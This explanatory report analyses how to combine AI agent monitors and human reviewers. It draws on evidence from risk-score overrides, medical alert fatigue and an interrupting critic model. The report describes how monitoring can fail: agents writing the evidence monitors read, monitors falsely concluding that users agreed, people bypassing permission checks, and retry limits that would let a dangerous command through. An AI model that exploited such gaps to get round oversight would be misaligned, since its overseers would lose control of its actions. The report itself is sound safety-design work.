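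Routing has its own risk when a low score leads to less checking. In MASAI, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. This was safe with an AI that gave most cancers high scores, but B leaves 60 of the company's 100 harmful tasks unflagged. The company could add a second review when B flags a task, but it shouldn't cancel a review it would otherwise do because B didn't flag the task.

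## What happens when reviewers may overrule a score

A reviewer overrides a score or rule by replacing its result with their own judgment. Reviewers at the company override monitor A when they close one of its alarms or stop a run that it didn't flag. A second monitor can do the same if the developers let its verdict replace A's. Most of the evidence on whether overrides help comes from courts and probation services, where officials have used risk scores for decades and researchers can check the predictions against later arrests.

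### The broken-leg argument

The standard argument for overrides is an example Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema, but he won't go if he has a broken leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it.

The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to establish, almost determines the outcome, and is not in the formula. Few facts that reviewers find are like this. A probation officer may learn that someone has lost their job, but unemployment only somewhat raises the risk of a new offence, and the risk score may already include it.

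It is also hard to improve accuracy by overriding a formula. Suppose the formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 90% of the time. Reversing some of them improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer picks, which is more than five times its usual error rate. If the reviewer reverses 40 of 1,000 predictions, correcting 15 errors and adding 25, accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

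### Overrides in US federal supervision

The largest test, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers, usually after prison. The officers scored each person on 15 items, and the total placed the person in one of four risk levels, which determined how closely officers supervised them. Officers could change the level if they thought it was wrong. Official policy allowed this for certain groups, such as people convicted of sex offences. Any other override was "discretionary" and needed a written justification.

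Officers changed the level for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of the changes were upward. Cohen and colleagues then compared how well the original and the adjusted levels predicted a new arrest within two years, using AUC (another name for AUROC). These figures cover only the people whose level the officers changed:

| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
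| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Part of the fall comes from how AUC is calculated. Officers moved 93% of the sex-offence group to the highest level. AUC treats people at the same level as tied and counts each tied pair as half correct, so it would have dropped to nearly 0.5 even if everyone who was moved had belonged there. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test because they spread people over several levels, and they lowered the AUC much less.

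Rearrest rates are more informative. If officers had noticed real dangers that the score missed, the people they moved up should have been rearrested more often than others with the same score. An earlier study of the same system, with 58,524 assessments, found similar rates for the two groups. In the 2020 data, 16.9% of the people whom officers had moved to the highest level were rearrested within two years. Cohen and colleagues' regression on matched groups implies a rate of roughly 40% for people whose scores had put them there.

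The officers' written reasons suggest what went wrong. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the score already measured, such as drug problems or criminal history, which Cohen and colleagues call double-counting. Radiologists made the same mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. Officers also sometimes raised a person's level for reasons that had little to do with risk, such as the extra work that electronic location monitoring gave them. These problems occurred even though a supervisor had to approve every override.

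### Upward and downward changes in other places

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of overrides, covering eight risk tools. In studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. Ties probably explain some of this fall too, since most overrides in this field move people up into the same few risk levels.

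This problem is less severe in studies that compare original and adjusted levels across a whole population, because most people in them keep their original level. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) reports that overrides made a Canadian risk tool less accurate, especially for sex offenders, whose risk assessors raised too far. Assessors also relied on characteristics unrelated to risk. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) reports a similar result for 40,539 people in Ontario. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) reports that overrides did not improve prediction among 597 young people in Québec.

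Nearly all of these overrides raised the risk level, so excessive caution could explain the results. A Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), which Cohen and colleagues describe, is a useful comparison because most of its overrides lowered the risk level.

| Population | People | Share with an override | Upward share of overrides | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
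| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Worse |
| Young people in Québec | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No better |
| Guay and Parent's sample | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |

Assessors in Guay and Parent's study lowered the risk level of 144 people and raised it for 93, and the AUC among these 237 people fell. Too much caution can't be the whole explanation, because most of the overrides lowered the risk level. But Guay and Parent also found that upward and downward overrides had different effects, and the groups are small enough that the estimates of each effect are only rough.

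The loss of accuracy is not always large. McCafferty's *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* found that the original risk levels of young people in Ohio predicted new offences better than the levels adjusted by officials, but the difference was not statistically significant. Officials had overridden the original level in only 7% of 11,008 cases.

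Group decisions don't seem to solve the problem either. In Minnesota, panels that included a prison warden, a police representative and a treatment specialist set the risk levels of sex offenders before their release. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a study by Duwe and Rocque, who found that the panels overrode the score in about half the cases and made prediction significantly worse. How much worse is uncertain, because only 26 of the 650 people in the full sample were arrested for a new sex offence within four years.

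### Unequal costs and prevented offences

Defenders of overrides can reply that officers aren't only trying to predict arrests. In *Betting Against the Odds*, Frechette and Lussier (2023) studied 15,744 people in Québec and concluded that overrides come from a perceived gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it. An officer may agree with the score and still want to supervise the person more closely.

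One good reason for this is that some offences do far more harm than others. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of committing an offence with a harm of 100 units, and another has a 30% chance of committing one with a harm of 10. The expected harm is 10 units for the first person and 3 for the second, so the first deserves closer supervision. An AUC for arrests of any kind would count this ranking as an error. Cohen and colleagues counted new arrests for felonies and misdemeanours alike, so their results can't show whether the officers were preventing the worst offences.

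Unequal harm probably doesn't explain all of the evidence, though. In a study of 388 young people in Canada by Schmidt and colleagues, overrides also made the tool worse at predicting violent and sexual offences. And officers moved almost everyone in the sex-offence group to the top level, which removed nearly all the differences between people with high and low scores. They could have been more cautious about sex offences without losing that information, for example by moving everyone in the group up one level.

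The harms that matter to an official may also differ from the harms to the public. A judge may be publicly blamed for releasing someone dangerous, while few people hear about a harmless person in jail. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges felt less exposed to blame when an algorithm had recommended the same thing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they stood for re-election, with little change in how many defendants broke the rules.

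Another reply is that closer supervision may prevent the offence the officer feared, which would make a successful override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues answer that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates would match whatever effect supervision had, because both count the same arrests among the same people.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, looked for such an effect among 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were close to a cut-off between supervision levels. When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, the three-year rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The rate did not clearly change when officers chose lighter supervision than recommended.

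If the overrides caused these differences, officers in Georgia used both kinds well. But the officers chose whom to override, and the people they supervised more closely were older than the rest and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, though more for violent ones. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick people who are more dangerous than their scores suggest, so the true benefit may be even larger. This assumes that officers can recognise such people, which is the point in dispute.

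The federal results also have two possible explanations. The people whose scores officers overrode may have posed no extra risk, or they may have posed extra risk that supervision then prevented. Under the second explanation, supervision must have cancelled out the extra risk almost exactly, because overridden people were rearrested at about the same rates as others with the same scores. That would be a coincidence, but rearrest rates alone can't rule it out.

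### The judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions allow a cleaner test because a judge's legal task is narrow, which is to release most defendants while limiting how many miss their trial or commit new offences. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

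A strict judge may have few defendants who break the rules simply because they release few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss court or have a new arrest. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm also releases 80%, starting with those who have the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more or fewer of them, would therefore have an effect of zero. This separates a judge's skill from their view of how serious each kind of error is.

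The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. The court assigned judges by rota, so different judges received similar mixes of defendants. Some released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used the relationship between release and misconduct across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score were released.

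An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The rate was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released every defendant. When each type of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so a concern for serious crimes doesn't explain their worse performance.

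The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error is about 6 points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. But judges do seem to differ in skill. When early cases predicted that one judge's misconduct rate relative to the algorithm would be one point higher than another's, it was about 0.7 points higher in later cases.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They were no more experienced than the other judges and overrode the algorithm no less often. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained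 more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, adds that the better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. It calls the evidence suggestive, because there were only 62 judges.

### Conditions under which discretion helps

The better judges relied on relevant facts that the formula did not include, as in Meehl's example. Reviewers who give more weight to something already in the score lack that advantage. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice, even though that advice can make their predictions more accurate overall.

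Discretion can also help when the formula is designed for the wrong goal. In Virginia, a risk tool would have led to longer sentences for young people, because youth predicts new offences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges limited this effect by often departing from the tool. Many people would see that as an improvement, even if it made sentences less closely related to risk. But discretion also added another possible injustice, because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

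Organisations can try to keep the useful overrides while limiting the rest. Duwe and Rocque suggest restricting which kinds of case officials may override and how far they may move the score. In the federal system, officers moved 47% of the overridden low-risk people straight to the highest level, which a limit of one level would have prevented.

A stricter arrangement would allow an override only if a second tested instrument supports it. *Using a reassessment framework to determine critical case management needs* (2023) examined one such instrument, DRAOR, in a study of 2,076 people on parole in Australia. Officers score DRAOR again as a person's circumstances change, and its scores improved short-term prediction of new offences beyond an established tool. An officer who changes someone's level because of a new DRAOR score would at least be relying on evidence with some predictive value,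 but the study tested the instruments' scores, not officers' overrides. If both scores are available for everyone, a formula could combine them without letting anyone overrule either.

Another option is structured professional judgment, in which assessors work through a list of proven risk factors and then make the final decision themselves. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* explains that advocates consider this as accurate as a formula and more useful for managing risk. Even if they are right, that supports allowing discretion to improve risk management, but gives no reason to expect better predictions.

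Banning overrides has risks too. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who feel a tool has replaced their judgment may enter false information to get the level they want. False entries would be harder to detect than an open override with a written reason.

### Cancelling a monitor's alarm

In the company's case, reviewers would mostly override downward, because they decide which of A's alarms to close. The evidence from criminal justice is mostly about upward overrides, so it is less relevant to this decision than the number of studies suggests. The bail study is the most relevant, because its judges often released people the algorithm would have detained.

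Reviewers also have an advantage over probation officers because they can often find out what an agent has already done, while an officer has to predict what someone will do over the next two years. If a reviewer can see from the logs that the access control was never switched off, they don't need to defer to A's score. The case for following the formula is stronger when a monitor has to judge a command before it runs, because the consequences are still uncertain.

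Override limits from criminal justice would make little sense here. Developers of risk tools in that field have suggested that officials override at most 10% of scores, and perhaps no more than 2–3%. But 999 of A's 1,069 alarms are false, so reviewers should close most of them. They may also close true alarms out of habit, as doctors do with medication warnings.

Because so many alarms are false, the share of closed alarms that were false is a poor measure of a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who closed alarms at random would be right 93% of the time. Letting B cancel every alarm from A that B doesn't also raise amounts to the "both" rule. With independent errors, B would be right about 949 of the 991 alarms it cancelled, or 96%, but the other 42 would be correct alarms. This would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful task was less bad than about 23 false alarms. The company should therefore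 compare the share of cancelled alarms that are harmful with the share of all A's alarms that are. For B, the shares are 4.2% and 6.5%, a small difference given how many alarms B could cancel.

A verified fact could justify cancelling an alarm from A, even though the lack of an alarm from B doesn't. Suppose A flags agents that use an administrator's password, and the system's owner keeps a record of who has permission. If 60% of the harmless flagged tasks have a matching record but only 1% of the harmful ones do, cancelling the alarms with matching records would remove about 599 false alarms and lose fewer than one correct alarm on average. This is close to a broken-leg case, provided that A hasn't already used the record.

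The agent's own claim to have permission is much weaker evidence. If 60% of the harmless flagged tasks and 50% of the harmful ones contain such a claim, cancelling these alarms would remove the same 599 false alarms but lose 35 correct ones. A parolee can also mislead an officer, but an agent writes much of the evidence a monitor reads, and training may reward whatever gets its actions approved. In most of the auto-mode misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. A monitor that can cancel alarms should therefore check permission against a record the agent can't change.

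Some human weaknesses don't apply to a monitor. It doesn't face re-election, and its developers can make it apply the same rule every time. But it can double-count evidence just as a person can. If B reads the same transcript as A and also receives A's score, it may raise an alarm because of evidence already reflected in that score, just as a probation officer might move someone up a level for a drug problem that the score already includes.

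Letting B raise alarms requires a different safeguard from letting it cancel them. If B may raise alarms on its own, the company is using the "either" rule, which produces about 412 false alarms for each extra detection. The company could instead let B raise an alarm only on the basis of a few specific facts, such as a report from a system's owner that nobody authorised a change. Most upward overrides in criminal justice lead to closer supervision, which the person concerned can often tolerate. The company could likewise let B's alarms trigger a review or slow the agent down, and stop the run only after someone has confirmed the problem.

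The company could also look for reviewers who, like the better judges, improve on the score. It could assign alarms to reviewers at random, as the court's rota nearly did, and compare their results. But with ten reviewers, each would receive about 107 of A's alarms, only seven of them harmful. A reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful tasks would catch about six of the seven, and one who recognises 70% would catch about five, a difference far too small to tell them apart. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases and still found most estimates for single judges too imprecise to rely on. Unlike a court, though, the company can test all its reviewers on the same tasks, already known to be harmful or harmless, so it doesn't have to guess what would have happened if the tasks they stopped had gone ahead.

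## What alarms cost reviewers and the work they interrupt

When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found dismissal rates between 49% and 96%. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put the average dismissal rate for interaction warnings at 80%.

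Reviewers can be right to dismiss most alarms, since most alarms can be false, as A's are. But people who dismiss alarms all day may also dismiss the true ones. It is unclear how often doctors do this, since the share of inappropriate dismissals ranged from 3% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

### More alerts, less attention

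"Alert fatigue" can mean that people have too many alerts to sort through, or that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen before. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug warnings.

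Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

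Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians stopped noticing familiar alerts. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But in an earlier trial of alerts about recruiting patients for research, clinicians' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

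These results compare different clinicians, so something else about those who received many reminders could explain part of the difference. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't tell which dismissals were wrong. Still, clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed later copies 88% of the time, which suggests removing repeated reminders first.

Removing repeated alarms is riskier when monitoring AI agents than when prescribing drugs. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction warning if the patient had already received the drug. Overriding the warning is often sensible in that case, because the patient may have tolerated the drug. But an agent that has used an administrator's password ten times without harm could still misuse it the eleventh time. The company could merge several alarms about the same command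 into one, but it shouldn't silence every later alarm about the password.

### The reviewers' break-even point

Suppose again that the company's reviewers recognise 90% of the 70 harmful tasks among A's 1,069 alarms, or 63 tasks. Under the "either" rule with independent errors, they receive 6,026 alarms, including 82 harmful tasks. If c is the share of these 82 that they recognise, B increases the number caught only if

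82 × c > 63

This requires c to be above 77%. If the extra alarms reduce recognition from 90% to 77%, they cancel the whole benefit of B's 12 extra detections. If recognition falls further, the company catches fewer harmful tasks than it did with A alone, even though its monitors detect more. The general formula is

break-even recognition = recognition before × (detection rate before / detection rate after)

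When B adds less, a smaller loss of reviewers' attention is enough to cancel its benefit. If B were only a noisy copy of A, the two monitors would detect about 71 harmful tasks, and the break-even point would be 88%.

With the same reviewers and working hours, the time for each alarm would fall from ten minutes to less than two. Nobody has measured how much less harmful agent behaviour reviewers would recognise as a result. The company would break even if they recognised about 15% less than they do now, which is half the drop in clinicians' acceptance of reminders that Ancker and colleagues associated with one extra reminder per visit. Clinicians can rightly decline a reminder, so the two measures differ, and the comparison shows only that a loss of this size is plausible.

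The company could send alarms that only B raised to a second group of reviewers, so that they don't interfere with the review of A's alarms. The first group would still catch 63 harmful tasks. If the second group recognised only half of the 12 harmful tasks in its queue, it would catch six more, but it would have to read 4,957 alarms, which would take about 830 hours at ten minutes each.

Labelling each alarm with the monitor that raised it would take fewer resources, but whether it works depends on how people form trust. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, distinguish between trusting each aid separately and having one level of trust for the whole system. Reviewers who trust each monitor separately could be sceptical of B and still take A seriously, but if they have one level of trust for the whole system, B's false alarms would make them less attentive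 to A's alarms as well.

### People who approve an agent's commands

Coding agents can ask their users for permission before running commands, which makes each user a reviewer. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often and matter more to them.

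Anthropic tested users' attention with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even before many requests had built up, which suggests that fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic monitor.

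The same experiment shows how little a weak reviewer can add to a stronger monitor. The automatic monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Letting either one block a command would raise the total to 943, increasing the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People who get too many alarms may also switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Staff in some hospitals have deliberately disabled alarms on devices that monitor patients' vital signs, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital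 Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review that found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. If B's false alarms lead people to switch alarms off, the company could miss some of A's true ones even if reviewers never misjudge an alarm.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an automated aid must be to help people's performance rather than harm it. They defined reliability as the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

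This threshold is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for American air traffic control, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They got a similar threshold of 65%, but with an interval from 39% to 72%. An aid made performance worse in only two of the 12 studies they analyzed, both from the same research group. Without those two, the data would contain no crossing point between harm and benefit.

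The threshold is also a poor test when harm is rare. In the company's case, A judges 99.0% of tasks correctly and B 94.9%, so both pass easily, as would a monitor that never flagged anything. If the harmless tasks they correctly left unflagged don't count, A's reliability falls to 6.4% and B's to 0.8%, and both fail. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts aircraft conflicts. It passed their threshold when they counted all the cases where it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none of them.

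The share of alarms that are correct seems closer to what a reviewer experiences, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between this share and people's performance. Their studies don't cover conditions like the company's, because the lowest share in their data was 23%, while the company's is 6.5% with A alone and 1.4% under the "either" rule.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

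An alarm that interrupts the agent automatically can do damage even without a reviewer. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a critic, a small language model they trained to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the critic's predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

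They tried both responses, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table gives each agent's success rate without the critic and with the best of these four versions:

| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotPotQA) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
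| Simulated household robot (ALFWorld) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic lowered MiniMax's score on HotPotQA by about 26 percentage points. The GAIA test had only 30 tasks, so the smaller drops there could be due to chance, but MiniMax's drop on GAIA was too large for chance to explain.

Vasudev and colleagues traced all the spoiled tasks to interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. One agent, asked which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, knew the answer immediately. The critic intervened, so the agent began a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent then used up its steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer on 46% of HotPotQA questions with the critic, compared with 3% without it.

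### When interrupting helps

Whether a critic helps overall depends on how many failures it turns into successes and how many successes it spoils. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent would fail without the critic. The recovery rate r is the share of those tasks that succeed with it, and the disruption rate d is the share of the other tasks that now fail. The change in the success rate is

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

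This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d)

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen would have answered 58 correctly and 42 wrongly without interventions. The interventions made 11 of the 58 correct answers wrong and corrected 7 of the 42 wrong ones, so d was 19% and r was 17%. At those rates, interrupting would have helped only if Qwen failed more than 53% of the time. It failed 42% of the time, and the run ended with four fewer correct answers.

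In a 50-task pilot with the household robot, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the robot met the condition for interrupting. The high disruption rate did little harm because the agent rarely succeeded anyway. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

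This modestly supports using a pilot to make the decision. The rule always matches the data that supply p, r and d, because it only counts gains and losses, so it has to be tested by checking whether the rates hold for new tasks. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8-point gain as directional evidence because it is close to the smallest effect they could detect. Some of their counts also conflict with their main results. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, they report 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged.

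### Does a better critic help?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to interruptions. Changing the critic's threshold never restored Qwen's original 57% success rate on HotPotQA. Interrupting Qwen at random, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only tasks that would otherwise fail, would have raised the three agents' success rates by just 4 to 8 percentage points.

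But for MiniMax, a perfect critic would turn a loss of 26 points into a gain of 4, so the critic's accuracy matters a great deal. The real critic raised many false alarms despite its AUROC. It intervened at least three times on 78 of the run's 100 questions. Only 42 of the 100 would have failed without it, so at least 36 of the 78 were questions that Qwen would have answered correctly.

The effects of the monitor and the agent can be separated. Let h be the chance that an interruption rescues a task that would have failed, and s the chance that it spoils one that would have succeeded. Interrupting flagged tasks then increases success only if

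odds of failure after a flag > s / h

The left side depends on the monitor's likelihood ratio and the base rate, and the right side depends on the agent and the kind of interruption. A better monitor helps by raising the odds, and a less disruptive interruption helps by lowering s.

### When a missed failure is worse than a spoiled task

The rule of Vasudev and colleagues counts every task equally, so rescuing one makes up for spoiling another. That suits an agent that answers questions, but not one that might delete a database. If a missed failure is L times as bad as a spoiled task, each rescue counts L times and the condition becomes

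p > d / (L × r + d)

With the household robot's rates, the threshold falls from 82% to 32% if L is 10, and to about 4.5% if L is 100. Interruptions can therefore make an agent safer even when they make it less successful.

The company can apply the same reasoning to automatic blocks. Suppose a block prevents the harm in half of the harmful tasks it affects and spoils a fifth of the harmless ones. Letting B block tasks that A doesn't flag would affect 12 harmful tasks and 4,945 harmless ones, preventing six harms and spoiling 989 harmless tasks. This would be worthwhile only if a harm were at least 165 times as bad as a spoiled task.

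The figure of one half may be too pessimistic for some harms. Vasudev and colleagues counted a rescue only if the agent went on to complete the task correctly. But blocking the command is enough to stop an agent from switching off an access control. If the agent then gives up, it fails its task but does no harm.

Their practical advice also needs changing for safety. They recommend not intervening in the first two steps, which would be reckless if the agent's first command could be destructive. They also suggest letting the agent finish the task twice and choosing the better result, which could have raised success on HotPotQA by 7 to 11 points if the better result were always chosen. But rejecting a run can't undo a data leak that happened during it.

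Stopping a run can also save money. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor cut a small coding agent's use of text tokens by 34% and raised the share of correct outputs from 18% to 22%, with a false-alarm rate of 14%. The condition above omits such savings.

### Making a false alarm cheaper

If a blocked agent only has to try again, many more false alarms are acceptable. If B's extra blocks spoiled one harmless task in 50 instead of one in five, the company would lose 99 tasks instead of 989. Blocking would then be worthwhile if a harm were at least about 17 times as bad as a spoiled task.

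When the monitor in Claude Code blocks a command, it returns a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one. OpenAI's system works in much the same way. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative count of 10,000 actions for that system, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automatic reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found another way in four of those cases, and the other three reached the user.

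The kind of interruption can also depend on what is at stake. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to those that only gather information. It spaces out its interventions and chooses the least disruptive response. The company could similarly pause a command that deletes data when B flags it, but only log a flagged command that reads a file.

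Repeated blocks need a limit, or an agent could spend its whole run in a loop, as MiniMax did. But reaching the limit should not let a blocked action through. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that intervenes at most five times in a row, so that it doesn't stall the agent indefinitely. This is reasonable for a system meant to keep an agent from wasting effort, but if a safety monitor had the same limit, an agent could get a dangerous command through by trying six times. Claude Code instead stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

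## What people do when monitors stay silent

Even if A and B can each raise an alarm, 93,974 of the company's 100,000 tasks set off none. The company may take this as evidence that its agents are safe and give them more access, riskier tasks or less supervision. A monitor can therefore lower safety even when its alarms are correct, if people trust its silence more than they should.

### How a backup can backfire

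After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. His three reasons were shared causes of failure, shirking, and people taking more risk because they have a backup.

A spare aircraft engine illustrates shared causes of failure. It can keep the plane in the air, but it can also catch fire and destroy the other engines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's calculation, which assumes that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines. If each engine fails with probability p and the plane can fly on one, the chance of a crash with n engines is

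1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Safety equipment can also cause an accident directly. The Fermi reactor in Michigan nearly melted down in 1966 after a safety device inside it broke off and blocked the coolant. *Beyond Normal Accidents* cites this case but objects to treating redundancy as the only way to engineer safety, since other methods may not add the same complexity.

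Guards can also help the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that guards were responsible for 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database. AI monitors raise a similar concern because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build them from their own internal models. A flaw from training could then affect both the agent and its monitor. If monitor B can also cancel alarms, it could do damage that would be impossible without it.

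Shirking happens when people take less care because they expect others to catch any mistakes. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but we can't tell from this crash alone whether fewer would have done better.

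A probe gives the same score whatever other monitors are running, but the people who maintain the monitors can put in less effort when another one is added. Suppose the company adds B, whose errors are independent of A's, and then neglects A. If A's detection rate falls from 70% to below 50%, the two monitors together detect less than A did alone before.

Sagan's example of people taking more risk is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather made both the primary and secondary rubber seals in a booster rocket fail. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, had doubted that the primary seal would work in the cold. Four senior managers at first supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the secondary seal.

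Other accounts of the decision emphasise pressure to launch or an engineering culture that accepted risks unless someone could prove them extreme. These explanations are compatible with Sagan's, so the case shows that a backup can encourage risk but not how often it does.

### How strong are these effects?

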